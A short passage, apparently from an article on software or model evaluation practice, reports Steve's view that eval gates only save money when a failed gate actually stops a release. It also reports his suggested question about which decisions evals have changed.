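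Those savings exist only if failing the gate stops a release. Steve describes teams that get their eval results after deciding to ship, or that have never enforced their pass mark. He suggests asking a team to name the last decision that changed because of an eval. If the team can't name one after a year of releases, it should find out whether all the candidates were sound, the tests missed the bad ones, or someone ignored the results.
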